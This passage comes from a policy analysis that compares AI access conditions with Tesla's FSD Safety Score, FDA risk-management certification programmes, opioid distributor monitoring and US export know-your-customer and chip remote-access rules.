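GAO's next investigation, published in July 2022, tested the sellers. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that two of three orders for category 3 sources succeeded, although no regulator had licensed the buyers. The third failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent. GAO recommended that sellers confirm every category 3 licence with the regulator. In December 2022, NRC staff proposed a rule that would have required sellers to verify licences through the NRC's online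 system or with the issuing authority (NRC, 2024). AI providers can likewise check every certificate with its issuer, as Anthropic's request for independent links allows. A cloud platform should ask the provider whether it has approved a customer instead of relying on a letter from the customer.

### Tesla's Safety Score

In October 2021 Tesla opened its Full Self-Driving Beta to owners with a high Safety Score, which the car calculated from sensor data on their driving. The beta software steered the car on city streets while the driver watched and stayed ready to take over. Claims Journal (2021) reported that Tesla had first limited the beta to 2,000 customers, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked for the criteria Tesla used to admit more.

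Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* gives the formula for the first version. With the figures rounded, it is:

PCF = 0.683 × 1.023^W × 1.127^B × 1.020^T × 1.001^F × 1.318^D

Score = 115.4 − 22.5 × PCF

PCF is the predicted number of collisions per 1.6 million kilometres. W is the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 kilometres, and B, T and F are percentages for hard braking, aggressive turning and following too closely. D is 1 if Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, shut itself off for the rest of a trip after three warnings to an inattentive driver, and 0 otherwise. Tesla averaged the daily scores over up to 30 days, weighted by distance. A driver with no faults has a PCF of 0.683 and scores 100.

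Working backwards from the formula shows how much risk Tesla accepted at each threshold.

| Date | Minimum score | Predicted collisions at that score, relative to 100 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 100 at first | 1.0 | About 1,000 owners |
| Until June 2022 | 98 | 1.1 | Not stated |
| June 2022 | 95, with one driver reported at 93 | 1.3 | About 100,000 cars |
| September 2022 | 80 | 2.3 | Expanding to 160,000 owners |
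| November 2022 | None | No limit | Any North American owner who had bought the option |

Within 14 months, Tesla went from requiring a perfect safety score to requiring none. By September 2022 the threshold was 80, which Tesla expected most drivers to reach, so it excluded relatively few people. By November the option cost $15,000, and owners who had paid for it had good reason to press for access. The first threshold comes from Fortune (2021), and the later ones come from Tesla North's *Tesla Keeps Rolling Out FSD Beta, Includes 93 Safety Score* (2022), Tesla Oracle's *Tesla owners with a safety score of 80 should get the invitation* (2022) and Hope's *Tesla’s Full Self Driving Software Now Open to All* (2022).

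The score also mostly measured the wrong skill. The beta required drivers to supervise software, but four of the five factors measured how they drove by themselves. Only D was about attention while Autopilot was on, and it had little weight. A driver who was shut out of Autopilot every day for inattention but otherwise drove perfectly would still have scored 95, which was enough on score alone to qualify in June 2022. An AI provider could make a similar mistake if it tested a customer's reviewers on their technical knowledge and not on whether they catch misuse.

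Evidence on safety is poor. *Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash* (Mihalascu, 2021) reported the company's claim, which covered the roughly 150,000 cars then using the score. Tesla gave no sign that it had adjusted the figure for the kind of driver who opts in, and people who wanted the beta had a reason to drive gently while being scored. The figure is also about driving in general, so it can't show whether high scorers supervised the beta better.

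Events after Tesla dropped the threshold don't settle the matter either. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reported a recall three months later, but regulators were concerned about how the software behaved at intersections and its failure to always follow speed limits, faults that could affect a driver with any score. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Involved In 736 Crashes And 17 Deaths* relayed a *Washington Post* count of crashes since 2019 and linked a sharp rise in deaths to the system's expansion from 12,000 to almost 400,000 vehicles in about a year. With that growth, crashes would probably have increased even if the new drivers had all been as careful as the earlier ones.

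NHTSA's findings on Autopilot suggest that supervision during use matters a great deal. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes and concluded that Tesla's weak system for keeping drivers engaged had contributed to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The investigation concerned the kind of inattention to which the Safety Score gave little weight, though it did not assess the score itself.

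Better crash data might have shown whether the threshold helped. In March 2026 NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of relevant crashes. In a letter that June, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complained that NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how far their vehicles travel. Without those distances, outsiders can't compare the crash rates of drivers Tesla admitted at 98 and drivers it admitted at 80. To learn whether its entry conditions work, an AI provider would need to record misuse and total use for each group of customers, starting before it changes the conditions.

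## What certification of prescribers, pharmacies and hospitals shows

US drug regulators made supply depend on a buyer's capacity long before AI providers did. Under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow a dangerous medicine on the market but limit it to doctors, pharmacies or hospitals with certain training, equipment or procedures. This is the closest precedent for a capacity condition on AI access, because a seller has to check what a buyer can do before supplying the medicine. Outsiders can also find some evidence of whether the conditions worked in insurance claims and government audits, which they could not find in Tesla's data.

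### How a medicine reaches only certified sites

Congress gave the FDA this power in 2007, after many users of the painkiller Vioxx died of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA decides which drugs need a programme and approves each programme's contents, but the manufacturer designs it, runs it and reports on how well it works.

For the most dangerous drugs, the FDA can add "elements to assure safe use". It may do this only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw the drug's approval, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), an audit by the watchdog of the US health department. The FDA can choose from six elements:

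- prescribers have particular training, experience or certification
- pharmacies, clinics or hospitals that dispense the drug have certification
- staff dispense it only in certain settings, such as hospitals
- each patient has evidence of safe use, such as a laboratory result
- each patient undergoes monitoring
- each patient joins a registry

Requirements for training, certification and setting are conditions on capacity. The requirements about patients are different because a clinic has to meet them every time it treats someone.

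Before a pharmacy can stock a restricted painkiller, a pharmacist completes the training and enrols the pharmacy, and the manufacturer or its contractor adds it to a database. Wholesalers have agreed to ship only to enrolled pharmacies. The manufacturer may also audit the sites it has certified. If several companies sell the same type of drug, they can run one shared programme, and a pharmacy that loses its enrolment then loses access to all the products it covers.

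The FDA can fine a manufacturer that violates its programme up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, or up to $10 million if the violations continue. It can also declare the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship between states. But the law requires the FDA to avoid unduly burdening patients' access to the drug.

Restrictions of this kind have become the norm among REMS programmes. They applied to 31 of the 99 programmes in force at the end of 2011 and 39 of about 75 in late 2014, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an FDA briefing for physicians. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that they applied to 59 of 63 by May 2023. The FDA had meanwhile ended many programmes that only required a leaflet.

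### An antidote on site and hours of observation

In CAR-T cell therapy, a laboratory modifies a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, and a hospital infuses them back into the patient. The cells can set off cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous overreaction of the immune system, or damage the nervous system. Until June 2025, only certified hospitals and their clinics could give the treatment. According to the FDA, they had to have at least two doses of tocilizumab, a drug that treats the syndrome, immediately available on site for each patient before the infusion began. Each hospital also had to name an authorised representative to oversee compliance and make sure that the relevant staff completed training.

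The tocilizumab rule is a good model for a capacity condition because it concerns the customer's ability to respond to a known emergency, and an auditor can check it by counting vials. OpenAI's requirement that a biology customer designate someone accountable for safety resembles the rule requiring a representative, but no AI provider has an equivalent of the two-dose requirement.

Other programmes require staff time. When the FDA approved esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, in 2019, it restricted the drug to certified sites because patients can become heavily sedated or feel detached from their surroundings. Staff have to watch each patient for at least two hours after a dose. A long-acting injection of olanzapine, a schizophrenia drug that the FDA approved in 2009, occasionally causes delirium or deep sedation, so its programme required at least three hours of observation.

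Rules like these limit how fast a clinic can expand. If each patient must be observed for two hours, a clinic with four treatment chairs can give esketamine to at most 16 patients in an eight-hour day. To treat more, it has to add chairs and staff. An AI provider could similarly tie a customer's number of users to its reviewers' hours. Watching a patient after a dose is simpler, however, because the patient is in the room and the danger passes within hours. A reviewer of AI use may have to connect requests made over several days.

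### The inspector general's review of 2013

The health department's inspector general examined the FDA's reviews of 49 programmes. The FDA had concluded that only seven met all their goals. The programmes with elements to assure safe use did worst.

| FDA's conclusion | Programmes with elements to assure safe use | Other programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Met all goals | 1 | 6 |
| Did not meet all goals | 8 | 13 |
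| Could not determine | 8 | 9 |
| Reached no conclusion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 30 |

A programme with several goals counted as falling short if it missed one, and the most common shortcoming was that patients or prescribers did not know enough about the risks. In many other cases, the FDA lacked the evidence to decide. It therefore doesn't follow that 18 of the 19 restricted programmes failed to protect patients.

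The lack of evidence was a serious problem. Of the 49 reports from manufacturers, 23 left out information the FDA had requested. One manufacturer did not say how many pharmacies had lost their authorisation for breaking the rules, or how the amount of the drug it had shipped compared with patients' orders. The FDA had no legal power to demand this information. It could act against manufacturers that missed deadlines but never had, although ten reports were late. Of the 22 problems reviewers had found in earlier reports, 19 appeared again in the next ones.

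The law also required the FDA to evaluate the elements to assure safe use for at least one drug each year, but the agency completed only one evaluation in the first four years. The HHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations on enforceable reporting and timely reviews in March 2025, 12 years after the audit.

### Fentanyl for patients who could not safely take it

The most detailed evidence on certification comes from fentanyl lozenges, tablets and sprays that patients absorb through the mouth or nose. These drugs are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA approved them only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have developed a tolerance to them. In other patients, any dose can cause life-threatening breathing problems.

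A shared programme began in March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to take training and enrol, patients had to sign an agreement, and wholesalers could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents on the programme's first five years through a freedom-of-information request and examined them in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), published in the medical journal *JAMA*.

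Surveys found that 87% of prescribers knew after one year that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, and 92% knew after five years. The manufacturers and the FDA had agreed that 65% would be adequate. But insurance claims in the four-year report indicated that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had no such tolerance, though the inspector general later gave 42% for the same report. In the five-year report, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

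Most certified doctors could therefore answer the question correctly, yet a large share of the patients should not have received the drug. The doctors who answered may have been more careful than the rest, since only a small fraction of those invited had responded when the manufacturers stopped each survey at about 300 responses. The surveys also tested what doctors knew, but the danger to patients depended on what the doctors prescribed.

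The manufacturers' plan for doctors who broke the rules included penalties up to removal from the programme. In 2014 the FDA asked the manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance. They searched call-centre reports, the enrolment database and similar sources, and found no cases. These sources were poorly suited to the task, because a doctor who prescribes carelessly has little reason to phone the programme and report it. In five years, the manufacturers reported no prescriber removed for inappropriate prescribing. The FDA typically took eight to ten months to comment on a report. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal.

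The FDA had also weakened one of the attestations. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". Manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, and the FDA replaced the statement with one saying that the doctor understood the definition of tolerance. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version for a patient who did not meet that definition.

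*JAMA*'s figures don't include a comparable rate from before the programme began, so they can't show whether matters would have been worse without it. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined 99,601 prescriptions from 2010 to 2014, using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. It compared trends before and after the programme began in March 2012. Beforehand, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. The share dropped by about six percentage points when the programme started and continued to fall.

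Total prescribing fell by 27% at first, but began to rise after about a year and returned to its earlier level. The number of prescribers stayed lower, so each one wrote more prescriptions on average. Certification may have discouraged doctors who prescribed the drug occasionally without restraining those who prescribed it most. The programme also had no clear lasting effect on prescriptions for patients without cancer, which made up 72% of the total.

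The two studies used different patients and definitions of tolerance, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that certification reduced dangerous prescribing but that much of it continued. However, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's follow-up, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), the FDA found that abuse and other serious outcomes had increased relative to the number of prescriptions after the programme began.

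In March 2019 the FDA announced changes aimed at actual prescribing. Doctors would have to document a patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and a registry would record what happened to the patients. The manufacturers responsible for the safety programme included the maker of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Two months after the FDA's announcement, a jury convicted executives of that company of bribing medical practitioners to prescribe the spray outside its approved use.

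A parallel programme for long-acting opioids relied on voluntary training. By its five-year report, 88,316 prescribers had completed the course, short of the target of 192,000. Manufacturers reported that harm and prescribing had declined, but both had been falling before the programme started, so the FDA could not tell whether the programme had helped. In 2018 the FDA changed the programme's goal from reducing harm to educating prescribers, which is easier to measure but may not make patients safer.

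### Why the FDA ended two programmes in 2025

Certification takes time away from other work. In testimony to the FDA for the National Center for Health Research, a former hospital pharmacist said that some orders for restricted drugs took an hour or more to process, while a pharmacist could have to check over 300 orders in an eight-hour shift. That leaves an average of 1.6 minutes per order, so an hour-long order used up the time for about 37 others. The pharmacist suspected that staff under this pressure did not always follow the rules.

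Clozapine shows how a safety condition can hurt the patients it is meant to protect. The drug treats schizophrenia when other medicines have failed, but it can destroy so many white blood cells that an infection becomes fatal. Under the programme, pharmacists had to verify a patient's enrolment and blood monitoring before dispensing it. If the paperwork was missing, a severely ill patient could go without treatment.

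The burden was apparent early. When the shared clozapine programme ran into difficulties in 2015, the FDA extended the certification deadlines to protect patients' access, according to its *Information on Clozapine*. The agency later chose not to enforce some of the rules. On 24 February 2025 it stopped expecting anyone to take part, and on 13 June it formally removed the programme.

The risk remained, and the FDA (2025) still recommends regular blood tests, but it concluded that doctors now understand the danger much better than they did when it approved the drug in 1989. Its evidence included studies that together covered 20 years of data. Its outside advisers agreed that doctors should continue the tests but no longer needed to document them through the programme. Patients and caregivers had testified that the programme sometimes made the drug harder to get.

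Two weeks later, on 26 June, the FDA ended the CAR-T programmes. The FDA (2025) cited established treatment guidelines, doctors' long experience with the side effects and stable reports of harm. It also shortened the time patients should stay near a healthcare facility to two weeks. They previously had to stay near a treatment centre for four (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*). Transplant and cell-therapy specialists had pressed for the change, and their professional society had held a workshop in June 2023 with more than 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and others (ASTCT, 2025, *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies*).

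The CAR-T certification may have been necessary even though reports of harm have stayed stable. Hospitals may have become safe partly because the programme required them to train staff and stock tocilizumab, and they may have kept doing both. In that case the requirement served its purpose and the FDA could reasonably remove it. If hospitals let these preparations lapse, the number of serious reactions should eventually rise.

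The benefits for access are also uncertain. The FDA expects both decisions to help patients, particularly rural patients in the case of CAR-T, but neither announcement gives figures. In *FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL* (2025), CLL Society, a leukaemia patients' group, welcomed the change but thought the immediate effect might be minimal, because the treatment remained expensive and complex and few sites offered it. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many patients start each treatment, and how many suffer the known side effects, before and after 2025.

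Even so, the FDA gave much better reasons for its decisions than OpenAI did when it dropped registration for developers in 2022. The FDA named the risk, the studies and the safeguards that would remain.

### Opioid distributors and their pharmacies

Opioid wholesalers must keep monitoring their customers after approving them. They must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), run a system that detects suspicious orders from pharmacies, and report those orders. After reporting an order, a wholesaler must refuse to ship it unless it investigates and establishes that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market. The DEA can combine reports from many companies and notice patterns that no single wholesaler would see.

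Masters Pharmaceutical, a national wholesaler, set up such a system after paying $500,000 in 2009 to settle charges that it had supplied rogue internet pharmacies. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how it worked in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017). A computer program recorded each pharmacy's highest monthly total for a drug over the previous six months. If that total was 10,000 doses, for example, and a new order brought the pharmacy to 10,500 within 30 days, the program held the order. It also held orders that were unusually frequent or broke the pharmacy's normal pattern.

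Staff then had to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. They also had to get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the past month and review its file, including notes from site visits. Warning signs included long queues at odd hours and several cars with out-of-state number plates in the car park.

This procedure was thorough on paper, but hundreds of times staff neither followed it nor reported the order. They sometimes deleted a held order or reduced it until it no longer triggered the hold. They also accepted pharmacies' explanations without checking them, and failed to report orders even when the pharmacy's answers confirmed the suspicion. The DEA revoked the company's registration, and the court upheld the decision in June 2017.

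The dispute was over when an order counts as suspicious. An administrative judge at the DEA had thought that Masters needed to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and she found one failure under that standard. The head of the agency ruled that an unusual order is suspicious until an investigation removes the suspicion. The court agreed with this second standard, under which there were hundreds of failures.

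AI providers face the same choice when they ask customers to review flags. If a customer has to report only confirmed misuse, a team that investigates nothing will have nothing to report. Treating every flag as unresolved until someone records a reason for closing it would at least show the provider which flags nobody investigated. Masters' program also compared each pharmacy with its own past, so a pharmacy that had been supplying addicts at a steady rate for more than six months would look normal. AI monitoring could have the same weakness.

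Compliance staff at Rochester Drug Co-operative, one of the ten largest US drug wholesalers, found pharmacies with clear warning signs, but the company kept supplying them. In an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice to defer prosecution, the company admitted supplying pharmacies that it knew were dispensing opioids illegitimately. It also admitted misleading the DEA about its checks.

The company had strong financial reasons not to act. Its sales of oxycodone, a widely abused opioid, rose from 4.7 million tablets in 2012 to 44.3 million in 2015. Over the same period, the chief executive's pay, which included a bonus tied to earnings, rose from about $660,000 to $1.53 million. In 2012 the compliance department had only an administrative assistant and an officer with no compliance experience. The department later grew, and in March 2015 the chief executive complained by email, "can't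 believe how much we have stuck in this compliance thing".

Some of the pharmacies under scrutiny were also shareholders in the company. It was a cooperative and paid member pharmacies a share of the proceeds based on how much they bought. In fiscal year 2015 the largest customer, one of the country's biggest dispensers of Subsys, received $10.6 million, about a third of all such payments. Cutting off such a customer would have cost the company sales and angered a shareholder.

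The cases of these two companies show that better detection achieves little if managers can ignore the results. At Rochester, the compliance staff needed the power to stop a shipment without the chief executive's consent. An AI provider has the same conflict of interest with a large customer, and could reduce it by letting people whose pay doesn't depend on sales decide when to suspend accounts. We know about both companies because the authorities pursued them, so their cases can't show how often wholesalers neglect their duties.

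### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug programmes operate under conditions that AI providers mostly lack.

| | Restricted medicine | Restricted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | The FDA, under a law that binds every manufacturer | Each provider, through contracts and its own policies |
| Who supervises the use | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists, who can lose their licences | Often staff whose job requires no licence |
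| What the seller controls | Physical doses that a wholesaler can count and withhold | Access that a thief can use without anything going missing |
| What can go wrong | Mostly known side effects, some of them treatable | Misuse that can take new forms and harm people outside the customer |
| Independent evidence | Insurance claims, blood tests and reports of side effects | Little beyond the provider's and the customer's own records |

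The lack of a public mandate is probably the most serious weakness. A company that fails one AI provider's review can apply to another, but a pharmacy that loses its enrolment in a shared programme can't buy the drug from a competing manufacturer. The FDA can also make competing manufacturers follow the same rules, so none of them loses business by being stricter.

Good conditions on AI access are harder to write because AI has no established list of side effects to plan for. The FDA could require hospitals to keep two doses of tocilizumab available because doctors knew which emergency to expect and how to treat it. If a security tester releases a working exploit, it can't be recalled. Customers can prepare to cut off an account, preserve the records and warn the likely victims, but these steps only limit further damage.

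AI providers can check how customers use their product sooner than drug manufacturers, which don't see what happens in the doctor's office. The first insurance analysis of fentanyl patients came more than three and a half years after the fentanyl programme began. An AI provider that stores prompts and answers could compare a sample of a customer's use with the approved purpose in the first week. The provider loses much of this advantage under zero data retention.

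In the fentanyl programme, training and enrolment showed that a doctor knew the rules, but the FDA eventually asked for evidence about each patient. Anthropic's Red Team Access has a similar gap, because applicants describe or confirm their practices once and then run many tests. Anthropic could instead require the nine-person security firm to file the client's written permission before each test, and could then phone some of the clients.

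Suppose the firm runs 60 tests a year and Anthropic phones the clients for six of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the permissions were false, the calls would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one. If only three were false, the chance would be 28%. Six calls a year would therefore probably catch a firm that routinely attacks systems without permission, but would usually miss one that does so occasionally.

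## What export know-your-customer rules show

Under the know-your-customer rules in US export law, a company that sells sensitive goods abroad has to consider who will use them, where and for what, and must not ignore signs that something is wrong. Most of this concerns identity and use. But a buyer that shows good control over what it receives can qualify for Validated End User status, which makes it easier for sellers to supply that buyer and resembles a trusted-access programme. Unlike an AI provider, the government can seek prison sentences for people who break the rules.

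### The questions an exporter must ask

Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell servers full of AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which sales need a licence. The seller works through these steps:

1. It classifies the product. Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them have their own categories.
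2. It checks the destination and the buyer's parent company. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes also covers their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
3. It compares everyone involved with government lists. One of these, the Entity List, names foreign organisations that need a licence for US goods.
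4. It asks what the goods are for, because some uses, such as weapons programmes, require a licence even if the product would otherwise need none.
5. It looks for red flags, and resolves any it finds before shipping.

BIS's "know your customer" guidance gives examples of red flags. The buyer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, offer cash for something that companies normally finance, or turn down routine installation and training. The product may not suit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. In May 2025 BIS added warning signs specific to AI chips, including a data centre operator that can't confirm the site has the power, cooling and space to run them. This sign concerns the buyer's capacity, and a seller can check it by asking for electricity contracts or visiting the building.

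Sellers can't escape these duties by avoiding information. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. BIS therefore warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the final destination. But an exporter that sees no red flags generally has no duty to investigate what the customer says. The system depends heavily on salespeople noticing warning signs and reporting them, even when they stand to earn a commission from the sale.

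The ban on self-blinding suggests a sensible limit on zero data retention: an AI provider shouldn't set up its monitoring so that no warning can reach it. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing meets this standard fairly well, since OpenAI still gets a basic signal about each alert.

A criminal conviction for breaking the export rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a fine without going to a criminal court, set at $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from taking part in US exports at all.

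### Easier supply for buyers that accept inspection

BIS created Validated End User status in 2007, at first for companies in China. Sellers normally need a licence to ship controlled goods to such a company. Once the government has validated the buyer, sellers can ship approved items to approved sites without individual licences.

In return, the buyer must agree to on-site reviews by US officials, keep records and report on what it has received. BIS also considers the buyer's record of civilian use, its past compliance with US controls and its capability to meet the programme's requirements. These are conditions on the buyer's capacity, and the reviews let the government check whether the buyer meets them.

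BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended the scheme to data centres on 2 October 2024. Applicants had to describe their physical security, cybersecurity and customers, among other things, so an operator with good security that did not know who rented its chips would have been a poor candidate. The extension came much closer to a condition on AI access, because a data centre, like a cloud platform, sells the use of its equipment to others.

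The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the data-centre scheme into two programmes, one "universal" and one "national", according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in an FAQ that the owner of the chips should apply, which settled who would be responsible for a site where one company owned the chips and another ran the building. The rule also set baseline security obligations, but JD Supra (2025) reported that some of them would not take effect until 15 January 2026.

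The rule's conditions were never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule. Government conditions can evidently change as abruptly as a company's policy. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, whether the press release counted as a rule.

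On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the January 2025 provisions and replaced them with controls on remote computing. The new rule's summary does not mention the original 2024 data-centre authorisation, so a data-centre operator should confirm with BIS that the authorisation is still available before spending money to qualify.

Even a buyer that qualifies can't rely on keeping its status. BIS removed companies from the programme in December 2024 (BIS, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). In August 2025 it announced that Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, would lose the status for their factories in China at the end of the year. BIS presented this as closing a loophole and said it intended to license the factories' existing operations, but not their expansion. A company has less reason to invest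 in good supervision if it can lose the benefit however well it behaves.

Ordinary licences can contain capacity conditions too. A January 2026 rule on exports of certain AI chips to China requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires the applicant to list remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The laboratory can measure a chip's performance quite precisely, but the rigour of the buyer's screening is much harder to judge, and most of that screening happens after the chips have left the country.

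### How often anyone checks

BIS can send officers to examine a buyer before granting a licence or to look for the goods after delivery. It conducts more than 1,000 of these end-use checks in a typical recent year, but they have to cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

Two older GAO audits found serious weaknesses. In 2004 GAO reported that the Commerce Department had carried out post-delivery checks on about 6% of the licences it approved for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Officials often did not check whether the buyer was meeting the licence's conditions, and many lacked the technical training to judge. Some buyers may not have known the conditions. In 2008 GAO found that the department had approved five companies in China under the Validated End User programme without a specific agreement with the Chinese government on on-site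 reviews. The right to inspect was among the programme's main safeguards, but American officials could use it only if China let them in.

These audits are too old to show how well the system works now, but the shortage of inspectors has continued. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in June 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer's territory included four of the five countries that BIS identified in November 2026 as having a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

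Large fines deter much less when checks are rare. If inspectors catch 6% of illegal shipments and fine the seller twice the value of each one caught, the average fine per shipment is 12% of its value (0.06 × 2). A smuggler with a markup of 50% would still make a good profit. Prison and the loss of export privileges add to the deterrent for an established company, but much less for a shell company that its owners plan to abandon.

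BIS has a better way to handle buyers that can't or won't let inspectors in. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a public list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. BIS can take both steps without proving that anyone diverted the goods.

### Chips that went astray

Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because smugglers don't disclose their sales and the authorities see only the shipments they catch.

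Criminal cases give firmer figures for single schemes. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The conspirators had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over a much larger scheme involving about $2.5 billion in servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the conspirators had set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors while the real ones went to China. If that is true, a site visit would have exposed the scheme only if the inspector had switched the machines on.

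The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion covers all the reported deals, so it does not measure the value of any diverted chips.

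Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without moving them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. An inspector checking the chips' location would have found them in the right building, and would have had to ask who was using them to discover the problem.

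BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip without a licence could therefore rent one in another country.

### Remote use of chips from 19 November 2026

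BIS narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays.

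The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a single chip, this is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units (1,979 × 8). The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or 95 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

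Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes several provisions that make the rule harder to evade. An operator must add up the computing in data centres that work together as one system, even if they are in different places. A data centre that starts with permitted customers can need a licence when it later takes on Chinese ones, even if its owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they may face restrictions on future supplies.

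BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly.

| What the operator must establish | How it can find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Company registers and ownership documents | Owners can hide behind shell companies |
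| Whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls the customer | Shareholder records, contracts and questions about funding | Control may not appear in any register |
| How much computing listed customers receive across linked sites | The operator's own meters | Few, once it has identified the customers |
| Whether the customer is renting on someone else's behalf | Contracts, login records and interviews | The operator may see only the intermediary |
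| Whether a recommender system qualifies for the exemption | The customer's description and its pattern of use | Privacy terms may keep the operator from seeing the work |

An operator can measure computing much more reliably than ownership. The covert tests of shell-company sellers described earlier give little reason to expect every operator to identify the real owner. A customer could also split its work among operators. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators with no other Chinese customers, it would have 3,500 chips, more than four times the limit, but apparently no single operator would have crossed it.

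The rule also requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The seller has to do this monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Texas company in the example would therefore need a licence for its Malaysian customer, but not if the customer belonged to an American cloud company.

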